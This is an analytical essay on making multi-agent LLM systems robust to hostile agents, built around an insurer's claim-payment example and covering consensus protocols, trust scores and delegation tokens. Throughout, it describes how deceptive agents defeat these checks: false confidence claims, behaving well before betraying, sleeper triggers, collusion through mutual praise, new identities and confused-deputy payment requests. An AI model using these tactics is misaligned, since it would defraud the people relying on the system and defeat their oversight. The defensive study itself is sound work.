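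On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for systems in which a leader proposes an answer and two-thirds of the agents must accept it, and with 50 when a simple majority is enough. They estimated the two lower figures without running those systems, by assuming that the leader's answer would always rank about a third or half of the way down the list, so much of the gap follows from that assumption. The evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, and the paper doesn't report how many questions the evaluators would have got right alone.

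The stronger argument for DecentLLMs is that it has no leader to attack. It took about 221 seconds to reach agreement, regardless of the number of hostile agents. Systems with a leader had to start again after each hostile leader, so each one added to the time. However, Jo and Park simulated the worst case, in which hostile leaders come one after another.

Jo and Park tested resistance to hostile evaluators on a single question. The hostile evaluators gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the rest. Against eight honest evaluators, six hostile ones failed to change the result, but seven succeeded. An honest majority of eight out of 15 was therefore not enough, although the paper's formal condition is slightly stricter and excludes this case. The geometric median may have been a poor choice here. By the scores Jo and Park print, the ordinary median of each answer's total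 marks would have been 66 for two correct answers and 39 for the hostile one.

The method assumes that honest evaluators recognise good answers and score them similarly, but in Jo and Park's example the evaluators ranked a wrong answer well above a correct one. The hostile answers were also easy to spot, because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. Jo and Park acknowledge that widely scattered honest scores would make manipulation easier. The trimming filter has the same weakness when estimates are widely scattered.

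### Weighting answers by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, CP-WBFT, that uses no separate evaluators. Every answer has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher score than its own. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

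The agent can state how confident it is, or a small classifier can estimate its confidence from the model's internal activity while the model writes the answer. The classifier requires access to the inside of the model and a set of questions with known answers to train it on.

Zheng and colleagues report that the group can succeed when six of its seven agents are Byzantine, far beyond the classical limit of two. With the classifier and a fully connected group, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14% to 100% on both mathematics questions and a safety task. With stated confidence instead of the classifier, the share rose from 70% to 90% on mathematics. On the safety task it rose only from 26% to 30%, and in a star-shaped group with a faulty hub it fell from 17% to 4%.

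The six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that followed the protocol, tried to answer correctly, and reported their confidence honestly. The classical limit applies to agents that may do anything, so these results don't exceed it. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task and chose them so that strong models would do well and weak ones badly. The starting figure of 14% is about one in seven, as expected if the strong agent answered every question correctly and the others got every question wrong. The experiment does show that a good measure of confidence can identify one competent agent among six weaker ones. This could help the insurer with honest errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would help against a hijacked assessor.

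A dishonest agent can defeat the version that uses stated confidence by claiming to be certain. Because the rule uses average confidence, one agent that claims 1.00 beats six that each report 0.95. In a fully connected group, all six switch to the liar's answer at the first step. The classifier prevents this only if someone trusted can read the internal activity of every model. An insurer might have that access to its own agents, but it won't to a competitor's.

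### Letting the receiver judge

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to CP-WBFT in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* and propose a remedy called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent ignores the confidence its neighbours report and instead scores their answers itself, along with its own. Of the neighbours' answers that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it expects. It then reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own, or keeps it if none is better. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

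Lee and colleagues also criticise DecentLLMs for being fragile when scores vary widely and for requiring every evaluator to be able to reach every worker. Their own method works in sparser networks, provided that enough links remain after each agent has discarded F neighbours. They prove that each answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Each agent assigns these scores itself, so the guarantee offers no protection if the agent judges answers poorly.

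The two methods were compared in groups of seven agents, including hostile ones that gave poor answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows the average accuracy of the four strongest honest agents in fully connected groups, before and after the agents exchanged answers. Besides these four, each group had one hostile agent and two weak honest ones in the first three tests, and three hostile agents in the last.

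| Test | Strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A false claim of confidence ruined the results of CP-WBFT, even with a leading model. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the harm, but the strong agents still ended slightly worse than they started in all four tests. In a separate test, small open-weight models improved from 68% to 72% on 500 mathematics problems, so the exchange can help agents that have more to learn from one another.

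The results in the last row cast doubt on whether agents should revise their answers at all. The four honest agents, a majority of the seven, all began with the right answer to every problem, so counting first answers would have been right every time, with seven model calls per problem. Self-Anchored Consensus used 91 calls per problem, and most of the honest agents ended with the right answer on 93.3% of problems. Discussion also used more computation and lost some correct answers in the debates that Choi and colleagues tested.

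Counting first answers requires either a trusted counter or a way to ensure that all honest agents count the same votes. The older protocols provide the second. The insurers' agents could therefore answer separately, sign their answers, share them through a standard protocol, and leave the counting to a program that each insurer runs for itself. The models would supply the answers but take no part in the procedure. This works for an amount or a choice between fixed options. Self-Anchored Consensus is easier to justify when honest agents disagree and need to learn from one another's reasoning.

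It is also unclear how the method would fare against a more careful opponent. Lee and colleagues tested it in groups of seven or nine agents, against one kind of hostile behaviour, in which the agent reused a weak model's answers. They did not test an agent that writes a wrong answer designed to appeal to the receiver's judgement. They note that the method can also fail when an honest but overconfident agent gives correct answers low scores and discards them.

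### Agreement on the reasons

Insurers may want their agents to agree on why a claim is valid as well as on whether to pay it. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to certify agreement on meaning. Their system converts each agent's explanation into a list of numbers that represents its content, and accepts a group of explanations if their lists are close enough together. The result needs signatures from 2f + 1 agents, at most f of which can be hostile, so most signers are honest.

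The filter failed against agents that gave the same verdict as the honest majority but corrupted the reasoning, because honest explanations varied too much. Xu and colleagues measured each explanation's distance from the centre as an angle and set the limit at 0.65 radians, but a tenth of honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians away. Hostile explanations typically lay between 0.58 and 0.85 radians, and 90% of those written to evade the filter passed. Again, an adversary could stay within the range of honest answers, which is very wide in free text.

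Comparing the words used caught between 38% and 80% of hostile explanations at a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of honest ones, while comparing meaning caught at most 8%. A stricter output format helped even more. It cut the spread of honest explanations to about a twentieth of its former size and left the hostile ones as far away as before, so a filter could separate them. The insurers' agents should therefore name the clause, the cause of damage and the amount in fixed fields, and the protocol should compare those fields rather than paragraphs.

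Xu and colleagues also prove that, for the same guarantee, requiring agreement on meaning protects the verdict no more than a certified majority vote does. In their tests, the two rules accepted exactly the same tasks. Checking for agreement on meaning can still leave a better record of the reasons for a decision, which would help an auditor who isn't allowed to keep the agents' full texts.

A certificate can confirm the wrong side of a vote even when every signature is genuine. While auditing their own system, Xu and colleagues found a case with ten agents in which the eight honest ones split five to three. The two hostile agents joined the three, and the published tie-break rule favoured their side of the resulting tie. Five signatures were enough for a certificate, so the system certified the honest minority's view. The researchers fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote, which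 left at most about 2 more tasks in 100 undecided. The insurers could send those cases to a person.

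## Scoring agents by their conduct

In a plain vote, a hijacked assessor keeps its full vote even after the insurer has caught it cheating. A trust score instead ties an agent's influence to its conduct. Software compares something the agent does, such as the amount it proposes for a claim, with some evidence of the right answer, then raises or lowers the agent's score. The score determines how much the agent's next messages count, or whether other agents receive them. This repeats with each task, and in some designs an agent can regain lost influence.

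### Choices in designing a score

Each assessor could keep its own scores for its colleagues, but a persuasive liar could then win the assessors over one at a time. A central record avoids this, though an attacker who takes control of it can choose whom the group believes.

The choice of evidence probably matters most. Claims with known answers are the best evidence, but they are scarce. The software can instead use the opinion of other agents or of a separate model, but then the score is only as accurate as that opinion.

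The designer also chooses how quickly the score changes and whether it carries over between tasks. If the score changes slowly, an agent can cheat for longer, but a score that changes quickly penalises honest mistakes. Resetting the score for each task stops agents from building a reputation, but a reputation earned on carpet claims may be a poor guide to how an agent will handle flood claims.

Four recent designs use a central record that carries over between tasks, but they draw on different evidence. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions with known answers. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has other agents judge suspicious instructions. A-Trust, from *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), examines how a separate model processes each message. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a small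 checking model with agreement between different base models.

| Design | Evidence | How the score moves | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up rule | Known answers to ten questions | Fixed after the warm-up, unless random checks follow | Only through random checks |
| DynaTrust | Verdicts from a small model and a jury of agents | Slow gains and heavy penalties | Safe messages rebuild trust; a clean copy replaces an agent that falls below 0.3 |
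| A-Trust | A separate model's internal response to each message | Share of messages flagged over the last 20 queries | None after removal |
| MiniRep | A checking model and agreement across base models | Faster down than up | A run of good answers |

### A weighted vote among five assessors

Suppose the insurer now has five assessors, and an attacker controls three of them. Under the warm-up rule, each agent first answers ten questions with known answers, and its weight is the square of the share it gets right. The two honest assessors get 90% right, so each has a weight of 0.9², or 0.81. The three colluders get 60% right, so each has a weight of 0.36. If a program adds up the weights behind each answer, the honest assessors win by 1.62 to 1.08, although they would have lost a plain vote by three to two.

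Squaring decides this vote, because if each weight were just the share of right answers, both sides would have 1.8 and tie. Squaring widens the gap between reliable and unreliable agents, but it also magnifies the effect of luck, which can be large over only ten questions. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets seven or fewer right in about 7% of warm-ups, which cuts its weight to 0.49 or less. An agent that is right 60% of the time gets eight or more right in about 17% of them, which gives it a weight of at least 0.64.

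The attacker can easily get around the rule. If the colluders also get 90% right during the warm-up, all five agents have a weight of 0.81 and the colluders win by 2.43 to 1.62.

### How trust affects opinions

Abedini and colleagues studied groups that discuss a question, in which a score changes how much agents influence each other. They describe the discussion with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to explain how people's opinions change in groups:

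bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)].

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief in an answer at round t, and sᵢ is the belief it started with. The stubbornness γᵢ is how strongly that starting belief influences the agent. The resistance αᵢ determines how much the agent keeps its current belief when it hears from others. The trust weight wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that agent i gives agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

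Suppose four honest agents and one attacker all exchange messages. The honest agents start with no belief in a false answer, and the attacker always holds it. With γ at 0.2, α at 0.5 and equal weights, each honest agent's belief in the false answer rises to 10% after one round and settles at 33%. If trust scores cut the attacker's weight from 0.25 to 0.05, that belief settles at 9%.

Giving the attacker a low score doesn't protect agents that have no stubbornness (γ = 0). The attacker eventually convinces all of them, however small its weight. The lower weight only slows it down, so after ten rounds each honest agent's belief is 22% instead of 74%. Making agents more stubborn prevents the takeover but also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

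In this model, trust weights also can't help against an attacker at the hub of a star. The outer agents hear from nobody else, so the hub gets all their attention whatever its score. In tests with groups of six, attackers at the hub changed 65% of honest answers, compared with 33% for attackers in a fully connected group and 24% for attackers at the edge of a star.

Abedini and colleagues checked the equation against discussions among agents running on six language models. The agents stated their beliefs as probabilities in each round, and the equation explained between 85% and 98% of the variation. When fitted to the early rounds only, it still explained 77% to 97% in the last three. Opinions usually settle within ten rounds, though, so the last three may be easy to predict.

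### Testing the warm-up rule

In these experiments, the agents see the scores as numbers attached to each message. They are instructed to treat these numbers as the main factor in their decision and to follow agents with high trust. The table shows how often the attacker turned an honest agent's right answer into a wrong one, on questions the group answered correctly when no attacker was present. The figures are averages over star-shaped and fully connected groups.

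| Model | No scores | Warm-up score, ordinary attacker | Warm-up score, attacker behaves well first | Warm-up plus random checks, attacker behaves well first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up rule worked well against an ordinary attacker instructed to defend a wrong answer. But it made every group much more vulnerable to an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly. GPT-OSS agents resisted this attacker in 91% of cases without scores and in only 5% with them. The instruction to follow trusted agents seems to have overridden the agents' own judgement. Weng and colleagues' experiments showed a milder form of this risk, since agents with a good record persuaded others more often even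 without a score.

The last column adds checks on a random fifth of the later questions, so an agent's score can fall after the warm-up. Abedini and colleagues conclude that trust scores hold up against an attacker that adapts. However, three of the five models still did worse with scores than without them.

Random checks without a warm-up may be the better choice. Every agent then starts with a score of 0.5, and an attacker has no opening test to exploit. With this version, the ordinary attacker succeeded 35%, 5%, 2%, 2% and 16% of the time, in the order of the table, and each rate is lower than the corresponding figure in the last column. A patient attacker could still behave well for the first part of the main run, but this was not tested.

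For the insurer, random checks would mean either having staff assess a fifth of the claims or slipping settled claims in among the new ones. If one claim in five is an old one, the assessors do 25% more work for the same number of new claims. The checks should also cover what an agent argues for during the discussion, because the scores in these experiments depend only on its first answer, before it hears from others.

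### DynaTrust's jury and replacement agents

Li and colleagues designed DynaTrust for sleeper agents, which behave normally until a particular trigger sets them off. A small model reads every instruction that one agent sends another and lets through those it confidently considers harmless. It refers the rest to a jury of agents with suitable roles and sufficient trust. Each juror estimates the risk and states its confidence, and an estimate above 0.85 counts as a vote to block. The system then computes

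Risk = Σⱼ DⱼTⱼCⱼ / Σⱼ TⱼCⱼ,

where Dⱼ is 1 if juror j votes to block and 0 otherwise, Tⱼ is its trust score, and Cⱼ is its confidence.

The verdict also changes the sender's trust score. DynaTrust keeps a tally G of good conduct and a tally H of harmful conduct, and the score is G/(G + H). This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way in Bayesian statistics to describe uncertainty about a rate. A safe message adds c to G and an unsafe one adds c × Ψ to H, where c is larger for critical tasks and Ψ is a penalty much greater than 1.

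For example, if c is 1, Ψ is 10, and a new agent starts with G at 1 and H at 0, its trust after five safe messages is 1.00. One violation then lowers it to 0.38, and a second lowers it to 0.23, below the limit of 0.3. After 40 safe messages instead of five, the agent could commit nine violations and still have a trust of 0.31. Because the tallies never shrink over time, an attacker can build up a long record of safe messages and then commit several violations before its trust falls below the limit.

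When an agent's score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts all its links and starts a replacement with the same role, the same neighbours and an empty memory. This repairs the graph, so the other agents can carry on with the task. It also removes the fault if an attacker had corrupted the old agent's memory. But if the fault is in the base model or the role's instructions, the replacement has it too, and starts with a clean record.

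Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust in four frameworks with five language models each, using five programming tasks for every harmful request. It blocked 92.4% of the malicious actions, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defence called AgentShield. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, adding the trust history raised the share of malicious actions that DynaTrust blocked from about 80% to 92% and cut false alarms from 6.6% to about 2%.

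A stricter version that isolated agents after a single failed check blocked slightly more (94.8%), but the group completed only 66.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust and 85.4% with no defence. This is good evidence for using scores that tolerate occasional mistakes.

That tolerance also delays the removal of a real attacker. In a run of 100 turns that included 20 attacks, the sleeper agent's trust dropped visibly at turns 7 and 34 and recovered a little each time. DynaTrust isolated it only at turn 69, when its trust reached 0.226. The jury could still block individual instructions before then. But the planted requests in these tests came from a collection of openly harmful ones, and a jury would probably find it harder to spot an assessor that adds $300 to a repair bill.

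### Judging messages by a model's attention

A-Trust measures what happens inside a model that reads a message, instead of asking a model for its opinion of the message. Language models contain components called attention heads, which determine how strongly each earlier piece of text affects what comes next. He and colleagues suspected that unreliable messages produce recognisable patterns of attention.

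Their system gives each message and its context to a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. For each head in each layer, it records the attention weights a₁ to aₙ that the last piece of text assigns to the n pieces of the message, and takes their geometric mean, (a₁a₂…aₙ)^(1/n). It then averages these means over the layers to get one number for each of the 32 heads. Six logistic regressions turn these numbers into probabilities that the message is factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any probability exceeds its limit, the system withholds the message.

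He et al. trained these six models on messages that each broke exactly one of the criteria. The method caught 99% of irrelevant messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. It was much worse at detecting factual errors, catching 91% but wrongly flagging 33%. A model's attention can't reveal an error about something the model doesn't know, so they send doubtful factual cases to a second model that can search the web.

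In tests with four kinds of attack, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of messages in groups that weren't under attack. A language model asked to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. On physics questions, a fully connected group got 39.6% wrong without an attack, 74.5% wrong when an attacker planted errors, and 49.1% wrong when A-Trust filtered the same attack. When nobody attacked, the filter raised error rates by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, although He and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as less than 2%.

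A-Trust also keeps a record for each agent. If it flags more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes the agent. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones.

The rule is suited to catching attackers that cheat all the time. Suppose A-Trust flags 85% of malicious messages and 8% of sound ones. If an agent cheats in half its messages, A-Trust will flag about 47% of them overall, well below the limit. On average, an agent would have to cheat in about 94% of its messages to cross the limit. The insurer's hijacked assessor, which inflates invoices from a single repair firm, would stay far below that rate, and only the filter on individual messages could stop it.

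### Limiting the influence of copies

The warm-up rule counts three colluders as three separate sources even if they are copies of one model. Zhang and colleagues limit this with a cap. If m agents share a base model and the largest weight among them is p, MiniRep limits their combined weight to

p × [1 + 0.15(√m − 1)].

Three equal copies therefore count as 1.11 agents. In the example in which all five assessors weigh 0.81, the three colluders have a combined weight of 0.90. If the two honest assessors use different models, they keep their full combined weight of 1.62 and win. If they are copies of one model, the cap reduces their combined weight to 0.86 and the colluders win narrowly. If all five share a model, as assessors built to one specification would, the cap reduces all their weights equally and doesn't change the outcome. The cap also doesn't affect colluders that use three different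 models.

MiniRep also judges each answer before counting it, so an agent can't rely on its reputation alone. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and a second model looks for signs of manipulation. The agent's weight before the cap is

w = h × exp(3(q − q̃) − 8r) × m,

where h is the weight earned from past conduct, q is the quality of the current answer, q̃ is the median quality of all answers to the task, r is the estimated risk, and m here is a penalty factor for suspicious or unreadable answers. An answer of median quality that triggers a block keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its earlier weight.

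Reputation falls faster than it rises. An agent's recent average moves 30% of the way towards the quality of a new answer if that answer is worse than the average, but only 8% if it is better. One answer of quality 0.3 lowers a recent average of 0.9 to 0.72, and the agent then needs about 27 answers of quality 0.9 to get back to 0.88. After a block, an agent has sharply reduced influence for at least three tasks, and its record of suspicious conduct fades faster once it has given several good answers in a row.

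Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them hostile, on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and recognising emotions in text. They compared MiniRep with seven alternatives, including plain votes and older reputation systems. The table gives average scores and the best alternative for each column.

| Task | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
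|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Emotions, exact match | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Emotions, partial credit | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

The large gain in mathematics is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because it was present without an attack. Under attack, MiniRep lost 4.8 points, while Beta reputation lost only 0.9. Beta reputation is an older rule that keeps tallies like DynaTrust's but without the heavier penalty. MiniRep was also the only system that checked current answers before counting them, so much of its advantage may come from the checking model. The benefit of reputation itself is clearer in the emotion results, where attacks reduced exact matches from 18.5% to 10.7% with a plain vote, but only from 21.5% to 19.6% with Beta reputation.

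### Good conduct first, betrayal later

A good record shows only how an agent behaved when behaving well served its interests. In the weighted vote, the colluders needed only nine right answers to build a good record before they cheated.

Frequent checks make such an attack harder, but a colluder can cheat selectively and still look honest. Suppose an honest assessor gets 90% of claims right. A stronger model that would get 99% right could lie on one claim in eleven and have the same record. If it lies only about large claims, the insurer loses far more money than a 90% score suggests. The insurer could give large claims more weight in the score, as DynaTrust's factor c allows. It should also check whether an agent's errors all favour the same repair firm, which an overall score can't show.

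The designs differ greatly in how hard anyone has tried to defeat them.

| Design | Adversary in the tests | Did it know the rule? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up rule | Answered the warm-up correctly, then attacked | Yes, it knew which questions counted | Attacks succeeded more often than with no scores, for all five models |
| Warm-up plus random checks | The same | Only the warm-up part | Worse than no scores for three of five models |
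| DynaTrust | Acted on fixed triggers amid normal work | No | 92.4% of malicious actions blocked |
| A-Trust | Four existing attacks | No | 77–90% of malicious messages caught |
| MiniRep | Behaved well for 30 tasks; in one version, chose its active members by their current standing | Partly | Close to the best alternative in programming |

He and colleagues discuss attackers that know about A-Trust but did not test any. They argue that an outsider can't see the scores and so can't adjust its messages to them, and that an agent which first builds trust will reveal itself when it starts sending bad messages. The second claim is doubtful, because a short burst of bad messages would not reach the 80% limit.

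MiniRep faced the most demanding opponent, one that used the system's own current records to decide which colluders should attack. In four programming tests with this opponent, MiniRep beat the best alternative once, tied twice and lost once. When the colluders behaved well for 30 tasks and then all attacked, MiniRep won all four tests by one to three tasks in 100. Zhang and colleagues had included both attacks when training MiniRep's checking models, so an unfamiliar attack might work better. The agents also did not discuss their answers, so the colluders had no chance to persuade anyone.

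### New identities and mutual praise

Whether a banned agent gains by returning under a new name depends on the score newcomers start with. Suppose the insurer removes the three colluders and they come back as new agents. If newcomers start with a weight of 0.5, the three have a combined weight of 1.50 and lose to the honest pair's 1.62, but four would win. If newcomers start at 1.0, as in DynaTrust, two are enough. A low starting score gives some protection, but the group then ignores honest newcomers until they have proved themselves.

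None of the four designs adequately solves this problem. MiniRep starts agents with a modest quality record, but Zhang and colleagues assume that every agent keeps its identity and that a registry records its base model. The other tests also used agents with fixed identities. Fixed identities are a reasonable assumption for agents that the insurer creates itself, but newcomers to an open network would have to prove who runs them.

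If agents' opinions feed into the score, colluders can also raise their scores by praising each other. Suppose each of the five assessors rates the other four from 0 to 1. The honest assessors give each other 0.9 and each colluder 0.6, while the colluders give each other 1 and the honest assessors 0. A colluder's average rating is then 0.80 and an honest assessor's is 0.23. When each vote is weighted by the square of the assessor's average rating, the colluders win by 1.92 to 0.10, a bigger margin than in the plain vote.

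The warm-up rule and A-Trust avoid mutual praise because neither uses agents' opinions of one another. DynaTrust is more exposed because it relies on a jury. Suppose one honest juror has a trust of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, while two colluders have the same trust but claim complete certainty. If only the honest juror votes to block an instruction, the risk comes out at 0.29. A verdict that the instruction is safe would also improve the sender's record. Li and colleagues acknowledge that colluding jurors could protect each other this way, but they did not test it.

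MiniRep counts agreement between answers as a sign of quality and doesn't collect ratings. It treats copies of one model as a single source, so colluders need different models to make their agreement look independent. Zhang and colleagues highlight a mathematics test in which three colluders gave different arguments for the same wrong answer. MiniRep scored 73% on it, and the best alternative scored 55%. They also tested EigenTrust, a well-known system for combining participants' ratings of one another, but gave it the checking model's scores instead of ratings by the agents. The comparison therefore doesn't show how mutual praise would affect EigenTrust.

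### Skill in one task and honest dissent

A trust score can mislead even when no agent cheats, because an agent may be good at one kind of task and bad at another. Zhang and colleagues ranked seven models on each of three tasks. Kimi and MiniMax came first and second in mathematics but sixth and seventh in both programming and recognising emotions. If trust scores earned in mathematics had been used for programming, the two weakest programmers would have had the most influence.

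A score earned on one kind of task may be a poor guide to another. In the weighted vote, the honest pair might have earned its 0.81 on carpet claims and know little about flood damage. DynaTrust partly addresses this problem by choosing jurors whose roles match the subject, and MiniRep does so by judging each new answer on its merits. But Zhang and colleagues ran each kind of task separately, so they did not test whether a reputation earned on one kind does harm on another. The insurer could keep a separate score for each type of claim, but each score would then be based on fewer answers, so luck would affect it more.

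Scoring can also penalise an agent for being right when the others are wrong. This is most likely when the system has no known answers and treats the majority's answer as correct. Suppose the three colluders always agree and tell the truth on 60% of claims. Because they are the majority, they always match it, and each gets the full weight of 1. An honest assessor that is right 90% of the time rejects most of their lies, so it matches them on only about 54% of claims and gets a weight of 0.29. The colluders then outvote the two honest assessors by 3.00 to 0.58.

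The warm-up rule avoids this problem as long as the reference answers are right. A-Trust's scores don't depend on how many agents agree with a message, though an assessor that is right but writes badly may lose points for clarity. DynaTrust's jury checks for harmful instructions rather than unpopular answers, so dissent alone should barely lower an agent's score.

How MiniRep treats dissent depends on its checking model, which normally contributes 75% of an answer's quality score. Support from other answers contributes the other 25%, or slightly more when it is strong. Suppose most assessors say $14,000 for the carpet and one says $1,400, with support scores of 0.8 and 0.2. If the checking model gives the $14,000 answer 0.3 and the $1,400 answer 0.8, the dissenter's answer gets the higher quality score, 0.65 against 0.48. If the model can't tell the answers apart and gives both 0.5, the dissenter's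 answer gets the lower score, 0.43 against 0.61, and the dissenter takes a lower reputation into later claims.

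## Deciding whom an agent may obey

A trust score helps other agents decide whether to believe an assessor's figures, but an assessor with a perfect score may still have no right to order a payment. Before acting on a request, the payment agent also needs to know who sent it, whom the sender represents, what the sender is allowed to do, and who is responsible for the damage if the payment is wrong. It must check each separately, because a repair firm's agent may prove its identity beyond doubt without having permission to order anything, and an assessor may have permission even though nobody has agreed to cover its mistakes.

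### Checking one payment request

Suppose the second assessor asks the payment agent at 3 pm to pay $1,400 for the ruined carpet. The assessor's authority comes from two grants, which are signed records of what an agent may do.

| Granted by | Granted to | Covers | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | Controller | Household claims | $5,000 per claim | End of the month |
| Controller | Second assessor | The carpet claim only | $2,000 | 5 pm today |

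The payment agent first verifies the signature on the request. A certificate from the insurer links the signing key to the second assessor and to the manager responsible for it. All three assessors run from the same specification, so each copy needs its own identity. Reid and colleagues advise organisations against letting agents share an account or borrow an employee's login, because nobody can then tell from the log who did what.

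Next, the payment agent checks the assessor's grant. The claim number matches, the amount is below $2,000 and the grant has not expired. The agent then compares this grant with the controller's. Nobody can pass on more authority than they have, so a chain of grants allows at most the lowest limit in it, until the earliest expiry. If the controller had given the assessor a limit of $8,000, the chain would still allow only $5,000. Rejecting such a chain would be safer, since the excess suggests something has gone wrong.

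Like a controller's fixed rules, these checks belong in ordinary software, which should run them before the payment agent can release money.

### Grants that can only narrow

Agents can carry proof of their authority with them, as an alternative to having the payment system look up every grant in a central database. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests tokens based on existing designs called Macaroons and Biscuits. An agent that passes on a token can add restrictions, such as read-only access to a single folder, but can't remove any.

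A Macaroon achieves this with a keyed hash H, a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The payment system has a secret key K and issues the first tag. Each new restriction produces a new tag from the previous one:

t₀ = H(K, grant), t₁ = H(t₀, restriction₁), t₂ = H(t₁, restriction₂).

The controller holds the tag t₁. It adds a second restriction, which limits the grant to the carpet claim, and sends the assessor the grant, both restrictions and the new tag, t₂. The assessor could add a third restriction, but to remove the second it would need t₁, which it can't work out from t₂. The payment system has K, so it can recompute the tags and check whether anyone has altered the list of restrictions.

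Anyone who copies a plain token of this kind can use it, so one of the restrictions should name the second assessor and make the token work only with that assessor's signature. Narrowing the token protects the insurer from a bad assessor but not from a bad controller, because the controller still has its own, broader token.

A limit on each claim also doesn't limit the total. If the limit were $5,000 per claim, a manipulated controller could order 40 payments in a day and spend $200,000 without exceeding any grant. The insurer could add a daily cap of, say, $20,000, but a token carries no record of payments made with other tokens, so a central program would have to keep a running total.

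### The confused deputy

Suppose an attacker controls the third assessor, which has no grant for the carpet claim. The assessor tells the payment agent that the claim is approved and asks it to pay. The payment agent has permission to pay household claims, so a check of its own permissions finds nothing wrong. The payment goes through because the software did not check whether the third assessor was allowed to order it.

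Security researchers had a name for this before language models existed, the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider agents especially prone to it because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction. A request from upstream in a workflow looks like part of the job. In a related failure, an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it. The insurer can prevent this by applying its usual delegation rule to new agents, so that a new agent never has more authority than the one that started it.

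Checking authority once, at the start of a task, isn't enough. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The seller belongs to another organisation, and the company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

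The payment agent should therefore repeat the check immediately before it pays, especially after a delay, a retry or a handover. Short grants also help when notice of a withdrawal doesn't arrive. If the insurer withdraws the assessor's grant at 3 pm and the payment system doesn't receive the notice, the assessor can still use the grant for two more hours, whereas the controller's grant could stay usable for weeks.

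Shutting down a controller can leave its workers running with valid grants. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to every agent the controller started and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal gets lost.

### What a valid credential proves

If an attacker hijacks the second assessor instead of the third, the request passes every check. The signature is genuine, the grant covers the claim, and $1,900 for a $1,400 carpet is within the limit.

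| Credential | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a request | Someone with the assessor's key signed this exact message | Whether an attacker controls the assessor, and whether the amount is right |
| Identity certificate | The issuer linked the key to this agent and its owner | Whether the issuer checked carefully, and how many other agents the owner has |
| Chain of grants | People or agents with authority allowed payments of this kind | Whether they would have wanted this payment |
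| Signed log entry | The signer vouched for the entry | Whether the action took place as described |

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, acknowledge that signatures can't guarantee the truth of the data an agent submits. Signatures are useful because they let an investigator trace a false record to the agent responsible. In the insurer's case, the grant limits the loss to $2,000, but of the checks described so far, only the comparison with the customer's letter would reveal the extra $500.

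### Authority that grows with a record

The insurer could give every assessor the same limit or, as Tomašev and colleagues prefer, raise an assessor's limit as it builds a good record. They define reputation as a public, verifiable history of what an agent has done, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a particular task. Two insurers can therefore read the same record of a repair firm's agent and decide differently. One might accept the agent for broken windows, while the other might want a longer record before letting it quote for a roof.

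Under a scheme of graduated authority, an agent with little trust has a low cap on transactions and mandatory oversight, while an agent with a strong reputation works with little intervention. The trusted agent can have standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For critical tasks, it gets access only when needed and only until the task ends, and sometimes only after a human approves. If its reputation drops suddenly, software cancels its permissions and those of every agent further down the chain.

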